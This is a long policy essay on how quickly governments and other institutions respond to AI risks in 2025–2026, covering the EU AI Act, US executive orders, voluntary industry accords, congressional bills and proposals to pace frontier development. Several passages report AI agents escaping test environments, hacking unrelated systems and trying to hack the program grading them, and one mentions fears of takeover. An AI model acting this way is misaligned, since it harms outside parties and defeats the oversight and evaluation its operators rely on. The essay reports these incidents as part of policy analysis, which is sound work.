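The European Commission proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI according to its purpose. Software that helps the police judge whether someone will reoffend, for instance, would count as high-risk and carry strict duties, while most other software would carry none. As Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) points out, the proposal did not define general-purpose AI, so it did not cover a model that can both draft contracts and write computer programs.

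National governments had begun drafting a provision on general-purpose AI systems for the EU's AI Act before ChatGPT appeared, but ChatGPT made those systems the centre of the argument. In the last weeks of negotiation, in late 2023, the sides still disagreed about whether to regulate the most powerful models at all, and companies lobbied to keep them out. The EU's institutions signed the Act on 13 June 2024, almost 38 months after the proposal, compared with an average of 20 months for EU laws in those years.

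Starting early had mixed results. The first draft did not address the kind of AI that soon mattered most, but when ChatGPT appeared, legislators could amend a bill that was already well advanced, much as Congress had done with its drug bill in 1937. They agreed on the new rules about 12 months after ChatGPT's release. Companies had to follow them 20 months later, and the Commission could enforce them 12 months after that, so 32 of the 44 months from release to enforcement came after the agreement.

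Some of that wait was deliberate, because companies needed time to comply and officials had to write the detailed guidance. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but technical standards were not ready, and in 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone most of those duties to December 2027, with a later date for AI built into products such as toys. The EU passed the postponement much faster than it had passed the Act.

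The Commission's powers over general-purpose models did take effect on time. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Act may not cover this kind of testing, since some lawyers argue that it falls under the exemption for research.

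### Deepfakes and chatbots for children

Congress has legislated on one harm from AI, sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people. Internet users were posting them of actresses by the end of 2017, and a few states began changing their criminal laws in 2019. Congress did little until the tools became easy enough for schoolchildren to use. In the autumn of 2023, girls at schools in New Jersey and Texas found that classmates had made fake nude pictures of them, and in January 2024 sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift reached millions of people.

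Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent. Platforms had a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

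The law passed seven and a half years after the first deepfakes appeared, but only 11 months after the bill was introduced. Visible harm to identifiable children probably helped a great deal. Agreement on the remedy also helped, since hardly anyone in Congress wanted to defend the images. After a mass shooting, by contrast, the parties want opposite laws.

States have moved faster than Congress on chatbots that talk to children. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. Within two months, the Texas attorney general opened an investigation under existing state laws on children's privacy and safety. A year after the lawsuit, California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal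 thoughts and to regularly remind children that they are talking to software.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. States could sue companies for misleading the public long before chatbots existed, so these suits did not have to wait for new legislation. Courts may still take years to decide them.

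### What Mythos made visible

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model to a select group of companies and public agencies. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) said in a summary for members of Congress that models of this kind can find unknown software flaws, write working code to exploit them and carry out complex attacks with little human help. OpenAI previewed a model with similar abilities soon afterwards.

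Mythos is a useful test of whether visible danger speeds up institutions, because people could see the danger before it had done widespread harm. A bank or a software company could run the model on its own systems and see what it found, rather than wait for a count of victims, as British officials did with asbestos.

Senior officials reacted within weeks. In April, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Dario Amodei of Anthropic the same month. But Wiles was already leading work on AI policy, which Mythos accelerated, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). So although an executive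 order came two months after the preview, some of the preparation had started earlier.

Trump postponed a signing ceremony for his AI executive order in May because he feared that such a policy could make the United States lose its technological lead, according to Newsday, and signed the order less than two weeks later, on 2 June. The delay seems to have changed little, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The larger concession, made earlier, was to shorten the government's requested access to new models before release from 90 days in drafts to up to 30 in the final order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

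The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) treated the government's own computers very differently from AI companies' models. It gave security agencies 30 days to prioritise defending government networks and to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies. It also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

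The order gave officials 60 days to design a secret set of tests of AI models' hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered". In the same 60 days, officials also had to design a framework under which developers could choose to show covered models to the government before release. The order explicitly does not authorize any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

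Under Liu's rule, a regulatory lag ends only when there is an enforceable duty, a formal review or material help. By that standard, the order ended the lag for federal networks in about two months. The lag continued for AI developers because they could legally decline to take part.

The 60-day period ended on 1 August. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that the framework was still secret on 6 October and that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what developers had agreed to show the government, or whether officials had learned anything from it.

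The United States had also dealt with part of this problem before. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. Officials in 2023 were acting mainly on what they expected models to do, whereas the House Republican Policy Committee in 2026 could describe what the models did. Still, someone in government had recognized the general risk two and a half years before Mythos. The first rules disappeared because a new president disagreed with them, so it is hard to blame their absence in April 2026 on slow recognition.

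European officials also had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's model Mythos. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with the company, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The Commission's power to demand access under the AI Act was then two months away.

### The accord and its deadlines

Over the summer several AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked into outside systems. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the largest firms at the White House and signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company. Each company promised to set up strong internal controls and a team to monitor safety, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of its board review the results.

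Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that its text allows for the steps to be made law later. They also report that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had already promised to, so the accord did not speed those up. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when the consequences of a hacking incident will grow as the models improve. Alex Pascal, the head of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

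The accord set no deadlines. These followed on 3 December, after the companies met with a government task force under the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and that the pledges are still voluntary.

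If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors about nine months after Mythos appeared. Few legislatures could act that quickly, and OSHA's fastest workplace standard took 15 months. But the accord is not really comparable to a law or regulation. It was quick partly because it skipped slow steps such as collecting evidence that will survive in court and giving opponents a chance to object. A company can also drop the audit if it later becomes inconvenient, without facing a government penalty.

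### Congress agrees on the problem

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a bill that would have made some of these duties compulsory. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

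Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a long debate but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible and had co-written the Take It Down Act, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for independent judges, wanted any federal standard to also deal with the growing number of different state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

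Warner told the Senate that he had not talked to any member of either party "that doesn't think we need to move". If that is even roughly true, doubt about the need to act was no longer holding the Senate back in September 2026. Senators disagreed about who should have the power to block a model and whether states could keep stricter rules, and more evidence about hacking would not settle either dispute. Cruz was working on a separate bill with Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, but wider talks between the parties had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

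Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, suggested that the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, and otherwise take up the matter afterwards. He may well be right that his colleagues would act this way, which would mean that Mythos and the hacking incidents were visible enough to prompt an executive order but not a statute.

By 4 December members of Congress had proposed three more bills: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the first two as stronger and more comprehensive than any earlier AI bill in Congress. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act,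 the only one with a Republican sponsor, is still a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, which would be remarkably quick, government testing would begin around July 2028, 27 months after Mythos. In those 18 months, METR's measure of AI ability would grow about 19-fold if it kept its recent pace.

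California and New York passed laws in 2025 that make frontier developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and Amodei says that Illinois followed in early 2026. An argument over who may stop a model's release is now holding up Congress, but the states didn't need to settle it to pass transparency laws, which give the public information about the models.

### Thirteen years in Geneva and one season at STOC

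The slowest response in the table concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners began calling for a ban in 2012, before any army was known to rely on such weapons. In November 2013 the states that belong to a UN convention on inhumane weapons agreed to discuss them. The talks began in Geneva the following May and continued for more than a decade.

On 21 November 2026, governments at the U.N. finally agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

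The convention's consensus rule held up the delegates, rather than uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon was. Any member can block a decision, and some of the members that build these weapons had little wish to give them up. In December 2023, the UN General Assembly, which needed only a simple majority, passed a resolution of concern about autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four. Such a resolution commits a government to much less than a treaty does, so the vote doesn't show that 152 states would have signed one. But it suggests that delegates spent most of the 13 years trying to persuade a small minority.

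STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its submission rules for 2027. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it far easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

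The committee wrote these rules for its next conference. It did not need the consent of the thousands of researchers who might submit papers, and anyone who disliked the rules could submit elsewhere. The committee also called the rules experimental, so a mistake would last only a year. It is unclear whether the rules work. In November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, while the two previous editions had drawn about 800, so reviewers still had far more to read.

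STOC and the UN talks differ in almost every way, including how much was at stake, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Together with the other cases, though, the contrast fits Tsebelis's account of veto players better than a limit on human thought. Italy's data protection authority, China's internet regulator, the American president and the STOC committee could each act without persuading a hostile legislature or a rival government. The EU needed its member states and Parliament to agree, Congress needs both chambers and usually some members of each party, and the UN talks in Geneva needed every participating government. The time to a first decision rises roughly in that order.

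The Take It Down Act is an exception that supports the same account. It had to get past both chambers of Congress and the president, but nearly everyone wanted much the same thing, so the number of people who could have blocked it made little difference.

Governments also moved faster when they demanded less. The American order and the accord relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. Italy's order was binding, but OpenAI could comply in four weeks by changing some notices and forms. The AI Act required companies to document and test their models in new ways, and these duties took effect 20 months after the political agreement. No government has yet imposed a demanding new duty on frontier developers within a few months of noticing a danger, so these cases don't show whether one could.

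### How far behind is the law?

Amodei does not say how he arrived at his estimate that the first government actions are at least a year behind the technology, and he runs a company that would be subject to the rules. His own proposal provides a standard for checking the estimate. He wants independent experts to test every frontier model for its usefulness in cyberattacks and biological weapons, for the risk that people lose control of it, and for its ability to automate AI research. The government could then block a model that failed. By that standard, American law was at least eight months behind in December 2026, counting only from Mythos, and would be more than two years behind even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately. A year looks like a low estimate for the United States, though it would be too high for federal cybersecurity, where the order followed the model within two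 months.

Others doubt that the law lags far behind AI. Will Rinehart argued in The Dispatch in early 2025 that existing law already covered much of what people feared from AI. He counted more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that applied to AI, besides consumer protection law, the power to recall products, and the courts. The Justice Department had already won a case against Meta over bias in housing advertisements, and the Federal Trade Commission had settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over unfair use of an algorithm. In Massachusetts, an advisory from the attorney general had been enough to make clear that the state's consumer law extended to AI. State legislators had 444 AI bills pending before the end of January 2025, and Rinehart thought many of them duplicated existing laws.

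The Italian order and the attorneys general's suits give his view considerable support, because in both cases officials applied a general law to a new product without waiting for a legislature. Part of Trump's order also relies on existing law, directing prosecutors to prioritize crimes such as fraud and unauthorized computer access when the offender has used AI. Measuring the lag only by AI-specific statutes therefore overstates it.

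However, existing laws are not always enforced quickly. Rite Aid used facial recognition software to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, according to the Federal Trade Commission, and it settled with the agency in December 2023. The law protected customers whom the software wrongly flagged throughout that period, but it did little to help them at the time.

General laws of this kind also mostly apply after someone has been hurt. That can be enough for a biased advertisement, because a court can order the company to stop and pay compensation, but it is much less useful against a model that helps thousands of strangers break into hospital computer systems. Prosecutors can charge any attackers who are caught, but no American official had clear legal authority in April 2026 to examine Mythos before release or to hold it back. Anthropic chose to limit access, and another developer could have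 chosen differently.

Rinehart and Amodei reach different conclusions, but both saw a case for waiting until the risks were clearer. Rinehart wrote more than a year before Mythos, which Amodei believes has made the cybersecurity risks clear enough to end the wait. He thinks biological risks may soon follow. For biological risks, the argument for waiting depends on whether governments will learn about the danger from a cautious developer's demonstration, like Mythos, or from an attack.

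## How can institutions act sooner without making worse law?

Institutions can act sooner without writing worse law if they do more of the work before a crisis and make rushed decisions easier to correct. The best evidence comes from medicine, where regulators have said in advance what proof they will accept in an emergency. Reporting duties and expiry dates have long histories and mixed results. Most arrangements for AI are too new to judge or have not been put into practice.

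### What haste costs

Some legal scholars think governments already regulate new technology too soon. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws to restrict it. The Catholic Church praised printing as a "divine art" before it began to worry about its authority. Novels, comic books, films and video games caused similar alarm.

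Dickinson thinks such laws tend to be bad because legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, while the biggest companies have the strongest reason to shape the rules. A recent Mississippi law requires social media platforms to check their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small competitor, said it lacked the means to comply.

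Dickinson and Frazier (2025) warn in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that a bad law is hard to remove once businesses have adapted to it. A California rule on furniture flammability effectively became a national standard, spreading flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic before people understood the health risks.

Both articles favor relying on the common law, the general rules on matters such as negligence and defamation that judges apply case by case. This works best when a victim can identify who caused the harm and sue them. But when factory accidents multiplied in the nineteenth century, American courts for decades made it harder for workers to win common-law negligence suits. Dickinson and Frazier accept that "truly novel, systemic risks" may call for narrow, temporary statutes.

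The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a standard example of hasty financial lawmaking. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and in June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. President Bush signed the Act five weeks later. In 2005 the Yale law professor Roberta Romano called its main provisions "quack corporate governance". One provision banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, although most studies had found that such work did not make audits worse. Romano argued that the scandals gave supporters a chance to pass ideas they had promoted for years.

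Later evidence is more favorable to the Act. It cost companies, especially small ones, far more than regulators had predicted, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from one of the most expensive requirements. But in 2014 John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers and found that the costs had fallen and that financial reporting seemed to have improved. They could not tell whether the Act had caused the improvement or whether it was worth the cost.

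Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 has a worse reputation. After a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford that May, the House of Commons took the bill through all its stages in one day. The Act banned pit bulls and other dogs bred for fighting, and courts had to order the destruction of illegally kept dogs even if they had hurt nobody. Parliament gave the courts discretion over this in 1997, but did not extend the Act to attacks in the owner's home until 2014. Hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018, though they might have risen faster without the ban.

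People remember both laws partly because critics attacked them, so we can't use them to judge how much harm haste usually does. A fairer test would take every law that a legislature rushed, match each with a similar law that it passed at normal speed, and compare how many in each group it later amended or repealed. Even this comparison could mislead, because emergency laws deal with situations that people don't yet understand and would probably need more amendment however well they were drafted. A legislature may also leave a bad law alone because people have adapted to it.

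### Finding out sooner

Officials can recognise a problem earlier if people are required, or have a good reason, to report near misses as well as disasters. American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA since 1976. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, which removes the most obvious reason to hide it. Flying has become much safer since then, though better aircraft and training also contributed.

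The new state laws on AI make disclosure mandatory. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports. Amodei says Anthropic supported such laws because the information could later help legislators target the most worrying risks precisely.

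It is too early to say whether the laws do this. The clearest warning of 2026, Mythos's hacking ability, came from the company's own preview of the model, and Congress has still not passed a law in response. The deadlines also limit how long a developer can stay silent, but not how long officials take to understand a report or act on it.

Incomplete reporting can delay a response as much as slow officials do. Liu suggests judging a reporting system by the share of cases it covers as well as by its speed. Suppose incidents double every six months and a regulator will act once it receives 100 reports a month. If companies report every incident, the regulator acts when there are 100 incidents a month. If they report only a quarter, it acts a year later, when there are 400 a month.

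Reports are also of little use without experts to read them. Dickinson and Frazier compare AI disclosure rules to the environmental impact statements that American agencies must prepare. A typical statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, yet federal auditors found little information on whether the statements are worthwhile. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that assesses AI models, would need about $84 million a year to do its job properly. Watney, who leads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, blames the center's underfunding mostly on inertia and a lack of political interest.

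The history of leaded petrol suggests that outsiders should check what companies report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving independent evaluators much the same access to AI companies that employees have. Some banking supervisors already have this kind of access to banks. The evaluators would examine how companies train models as well as the finished models, and would report incidents.

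In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The next month METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Outsiders would have struggled to learn this from official statistics or from testing released models. This early result is encouraging, but Anthropic invited the evaluators in, and a company with more to hide could refuse to be assessed.

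Governments could also look for danger before it causes harm. Watney suggests an observatory that would spend heavily on computing power to test how far the strongest models can get on dangerous tasks in a controlled setting. Nobody has built one. The government reaction to Mythos suggests that a convincing demonstration can get officials' attention within weeks.

### Getting the decision ready

Legislators can decide faster if someone has already worked out what to do. Watney wants detailed proposals and draft legislation ready before the next AI crisis, because otherwise Congress may pass symbolic laws or accept rules written by the industry. A crisis can make very large changes possible. Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, the United States had created NASA and the defence research agency now called DARPA, and had passed a major education law.

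Australia's 1996 gun laws show that having a plan ready can save a lot of time, but Sarbanes-Oxley shows that a ready plan may not be well tested. A plan for AI can also go out of date. Watney recalls that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally wanted models to learn from research on alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. Many now want to keep that research out of the training data because it can teach a model to evade safeguards. A law drafted in 2023 to require the old practice might now do harm. Drafting laws in advance is therefore safer for questions such as who may inspect or stop a model than for technical instructions to developers.

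A legislature can also delegate some decisions. The Dangerous Dogs Act let ministers add new types of dog by order, without another Act. In September 2023, after several fatal attacks, the government announced a ban on American XL bully dogs, and it added them to the list of banned types less than seven weeks later. The delegated power saved time, but it also made it easy to extend the Act's original approach without asking Parliament to rethink that approach.

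A trigger saves more time because the legislature decides in advance what happens when a measurement reaches a set level. One American programme automatically gives unemployed people extra weeks of benefits if unemployment in their state is both high and well above its level in the previous two years. In 2011 and 2012 unemployment was still high in many states but no longer rising, so officials had to follow the formula and stop the extra payments even though jobs were still scarce.

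Liu proposes triggers of this kind for the spread of AI-driven robots, along with funds that would automatically support affected workers. But there is little data to base a trigger on, because no widely used public system records which tasks the robots take over.

Several laws and bills on advanced AI apply their strictest duties only to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power. Dickinson and Frazier object that computing power may be a poor guide to danger, and that ordinary models will soon pass these thresholds. For example, if a threshold is 16 times what a typical developer uses now, and typical use grows fourfold a year, an ordinary model will reach the threshold in two years.

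Amodei's June proposal would use a computing threshold only to decide which models need testing, not which ones the government can block. A threshold set too low would therefore lead to unnecessary tests but not to bans on harmless models, though one set too high would still miss a small model with dangerous abilities.

AI companies have adopted triggers of their own, known as if-then commitments. A company promises to add specific safeguards if a model becomes capable of a specific dangerous task. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. It did this without waiting for an attack, which is the main attraction of such commitments.

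However, the company chooses the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and decides what to do next. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A few weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research. Amodei was asking Congress for a wait of 60 to 90 days. If-then commitments have changed what companies do, but a company under competitive pressure can choose a response that requires little sacrifice.

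### Acting before all the evidence is in

American law lets the FDA authorise an unapproved medicine in an emergency if it may be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for authorisation of their COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020 and received it three weeks later. The FDA fully approved the vaccine the following August. Months before the companies applied, the FDA had said that a vaccine should be at least 50 per cent effective. It had later added that companies should follow at least half of trial participants for two months or more after their last dose. The companies could therefore collect the right evidence from the start, and the FDA still had a large trial to examine.

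Emergency authorisation can also lead to mistakes when there is little evidence. In March 2020 the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19, and in June it withdrew the authorisation after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. The correction took a little over 11 weeks, much less time than legislators usually take to correct a statute. There is therefore good evidence for emergency authorisation, provided that the regulator sets a clear standard beforehand and keeps checking the results.

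Amodei would like medical regulators to prepare for AI in a similar way, by deciding now what it would take to accept a computer simulation in place of some experiments. Regulators could then adopt simulations as soon as they met that standard. This seems a sensible extension of what the FDA did with vaccines, though nobody has shown that it works.

Emergency powers to restrict something have a weaker record. If workers face grave danger, OSHA can impose a temporary standard immediately, without the hearings and consultation that normally take years. In 2021 a federal appeals court noted that OSHA had issued ten such standards in its fifty years, and that only one of the six challenged in court had survived. The case before the court concerned OSHA's new rule that large employers must require vaccination or regular testing, which the Supreme Court blocked in January 2022.

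The difference probably comes largely from who bears the cost. A drug company wants emergency authorisation and has no reason to challenge it, while an employer who must pay for a new safety rule may well sue. The success of emergency authorisation for vaccines is therefore weak evidence that an emergency restriction on AI developers would work. Congress could reduce the legal risk by stating clearly in advance when a regulator may impose such a restriction, for how long, and on what evidence.

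Some rules should not take effect as soon as they pass. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunrise clauses, which delay a law until conditions are met, such as the responsible agency having enough experts to enforce it. This would avoid imposing duties before anyone can check compliance. But opponents who failed to defeat a law could keep it from ever taking effect by denying the agency the money to hire experts.

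### Making mistakes easier to correct

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Dickinson and Frazier favour such clauses for AI because a rule's supporters would have to show that it was working. Sunset clauses also make deadlock favour a law's opponents, because the law expires if legislators can't agree, whereas an ordinary law would stay in force.

In practice, legislators often renew temporary laws. Britain passed an emergency law against terrorism eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs in November 1974. It was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting its powers for a quarter of a century. The US Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

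The other two show how an expiry date can help. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of them to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When Congress had to vote on that provision again in 2015, it ended the bulk collection. The deadline mattered because legislators knew much more by then. Without new information, they may simply repeat their original vote.

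Scheduled reviews can supply that information. Dickinson and Frazier think the law itself should say who will review it, what they will measure and which findings would lead to revision or repeal. Otherwise, they warn, the review can become a formality. They doubt that American politicians will accept such arrangements, because voters reward visible action and may see a correction as backing down. That may be too pessimistic, since Congress put expiry dates in the PATRIOT Act in the fearful weeks after the September 11 attacks. The evidence suggests that expiry dates give legislators a useful opportunity to correct a hasty law but don't guarantee that they will use it.

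### Slowing the technology instead

Slowing a technology can do as much good as speeding up the law. If a harm takes twice as long to double, it grows only as much during a two-year wait for a law as it otherwise would in one year.

In September 2026 Amodei argued that AI developers needed to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a recent incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face had shown the risks. A large group of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet. The case for delay also depended on how developers would use the time. Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers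 from them, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace of progress at the frontier. Under one of the speed limits, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next.

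The waiting period would not stop research, because developers could continue with their older models. It would matter most if AI made each generation much faster to build. Suppose one generation takes 180 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without other limits, even an endless series of generations would be over within a year, since

180 + 90 + 45 + 22.5 + … = 360 days.

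Shortages of chips and slow experiments would eventually limit how quickly AI models could help build their successors, but a waiting period would set a limit in advance. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only about four to six successive models a year, however fast the research became. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow up to 26.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next generation of models from November to January, and is moving more than 100 employees into safety and security work. It says it has used the time to fix over 18,000 security problems in its systems. The six-week delay is modest compared with recent progress, since METR's measure of AI ability grows by only about 25 per cent in that time at its recent pace. The effect on the industry is smaller still, because Anthropic's competitors did not have to stop.

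Critics who want AI to slow down think the proposals do too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months.

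In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. China would catch up long before then, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate one during the pause. Amodei rejects a pause as unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe, and the benefit of a three-month wait depends heavily on that.

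David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes the opposite criticism. He calls the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), because large companies could afford the fixed costs of compliance and small ones could not. How far this is true depends on which models the law covers. A waiting period for frontier models would barely affect a company that adapts a small model for its customers, but audits could burden that company heavily if Congress later extended them to small models.

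Amodei also has a financial interest in the rules. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. The objection is strongest against voluntary limits, and a public regulator with its own experts would partly address it.

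It is also unclear how anyone would enforce a slower pace. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody has explained what pacing would mean in practice, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one now. The waiting period is more specific than most proposals, but an inspector would still have to distinguish research that improves future models from ordinary programming. A company could also use the new model to write tools that its researchers then rely on. Embedded evaluators might notice this, but no government has tried this approach.

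A compulsory waiting period would also need a law, so it would face the same delays as any other legislation. Amodei writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and VandeHei and Allen note that Congress had passed nothing in the 11 weeks after the September essay. Companies can start voluntary waits immediately, but each has a reason to keep them short while its competitors continue.

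## Can AI speed up the making of law?

AI already does some lawmaking work far faster than people can, most clearly sorting replies to public consultations. There is little evidence yet that this has brought any law into effect much sooner. The slowest steps are often those where people have to agree, and AI has done least to shorten them.

### Speeding up part of a process

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as that part matters to the total. The same arithmetic works for a statute. If a process takes T months and a share p of it becomes s times faster, the new total is

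T × (1 − p + p/s).

Suppose a law takes 24 months to make, and drafting and analysis take up 40 per cent of that, or 9.6 months. If AI makes those steps ten times faster, they take about one month. The other 14.4 months are unchanged, so the total falls only to about 15 months.

| Share of the 24 months that AI speeds up | Total if that share becomes ten times faster | Total if it becomes instant |
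|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 21.8 months | 21.6 months |
| 40 per cent | 15.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 80 per cent | 6.7 months | 4.8 months |

How much time AI could save in lawmaking depends much more on the share of the process spent on work AI can speed up, such as drafting, than on how fast AI does that work. In the EU's ten-year dispute over women on company boards, that share was probably close to zero, because the governments already had a text.

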